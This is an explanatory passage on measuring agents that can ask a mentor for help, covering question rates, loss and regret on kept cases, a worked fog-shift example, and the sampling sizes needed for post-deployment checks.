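Paplhám and colleagues describe a rule's performance with three quantities: the share of cases the agent keeps, its average loss on those cases and its average regret on them. The rate of questions is one minus the share kept. An agent can achieve zero loss on the cases it keeps by keeping almost none, so the loss means little without the rate. Measuring regret requires several labels per input or a simulation, but it shows how much the agent could still improve. If the average loss on kept cases is 0.10 and the regret is 0.01, a mentor who sees only what the agent sees could prevent very little of that loss.

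The next step is to freeze the threshold and repeat the measurements on data from a different source. In this invented example, two rules perform identically on clear images but not in fog:

| Rule | Questions, clear | Error on kept cases, clear | Questions, fog | Error on kept cases, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4% | 22% | 15% |
| B | 20% | 4% | 70% | 5% |

If the mentor is always right and each question adds a penalty of 0.1, the combined loss per case in fog is 0.139 for rule A and 0.085 for rule B. With a penalty of 0.25, rule A has the lower loss, at 0.172 against 0.190, a reversal that the error rate alone would not show.

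The test must use a shift that nobody used for tuning, because an advantage on a familiar shift can disappear on a slightly different one, as it did for the Mahalanobis detector. For an agent that learns from its mentor, the test should also track the agent over several rounds of questions and retraining. The agent should ask less often without its error rising on the cases it keeps.

After deployment, an agent may never find out whether the cases it kept went well, so the mentor should check a random sample of them. If 200 checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that catastrophes occur in fewer than one in 10,000 kept cases, the mentor would have to check about 30,000 of them and find no catastrophes.
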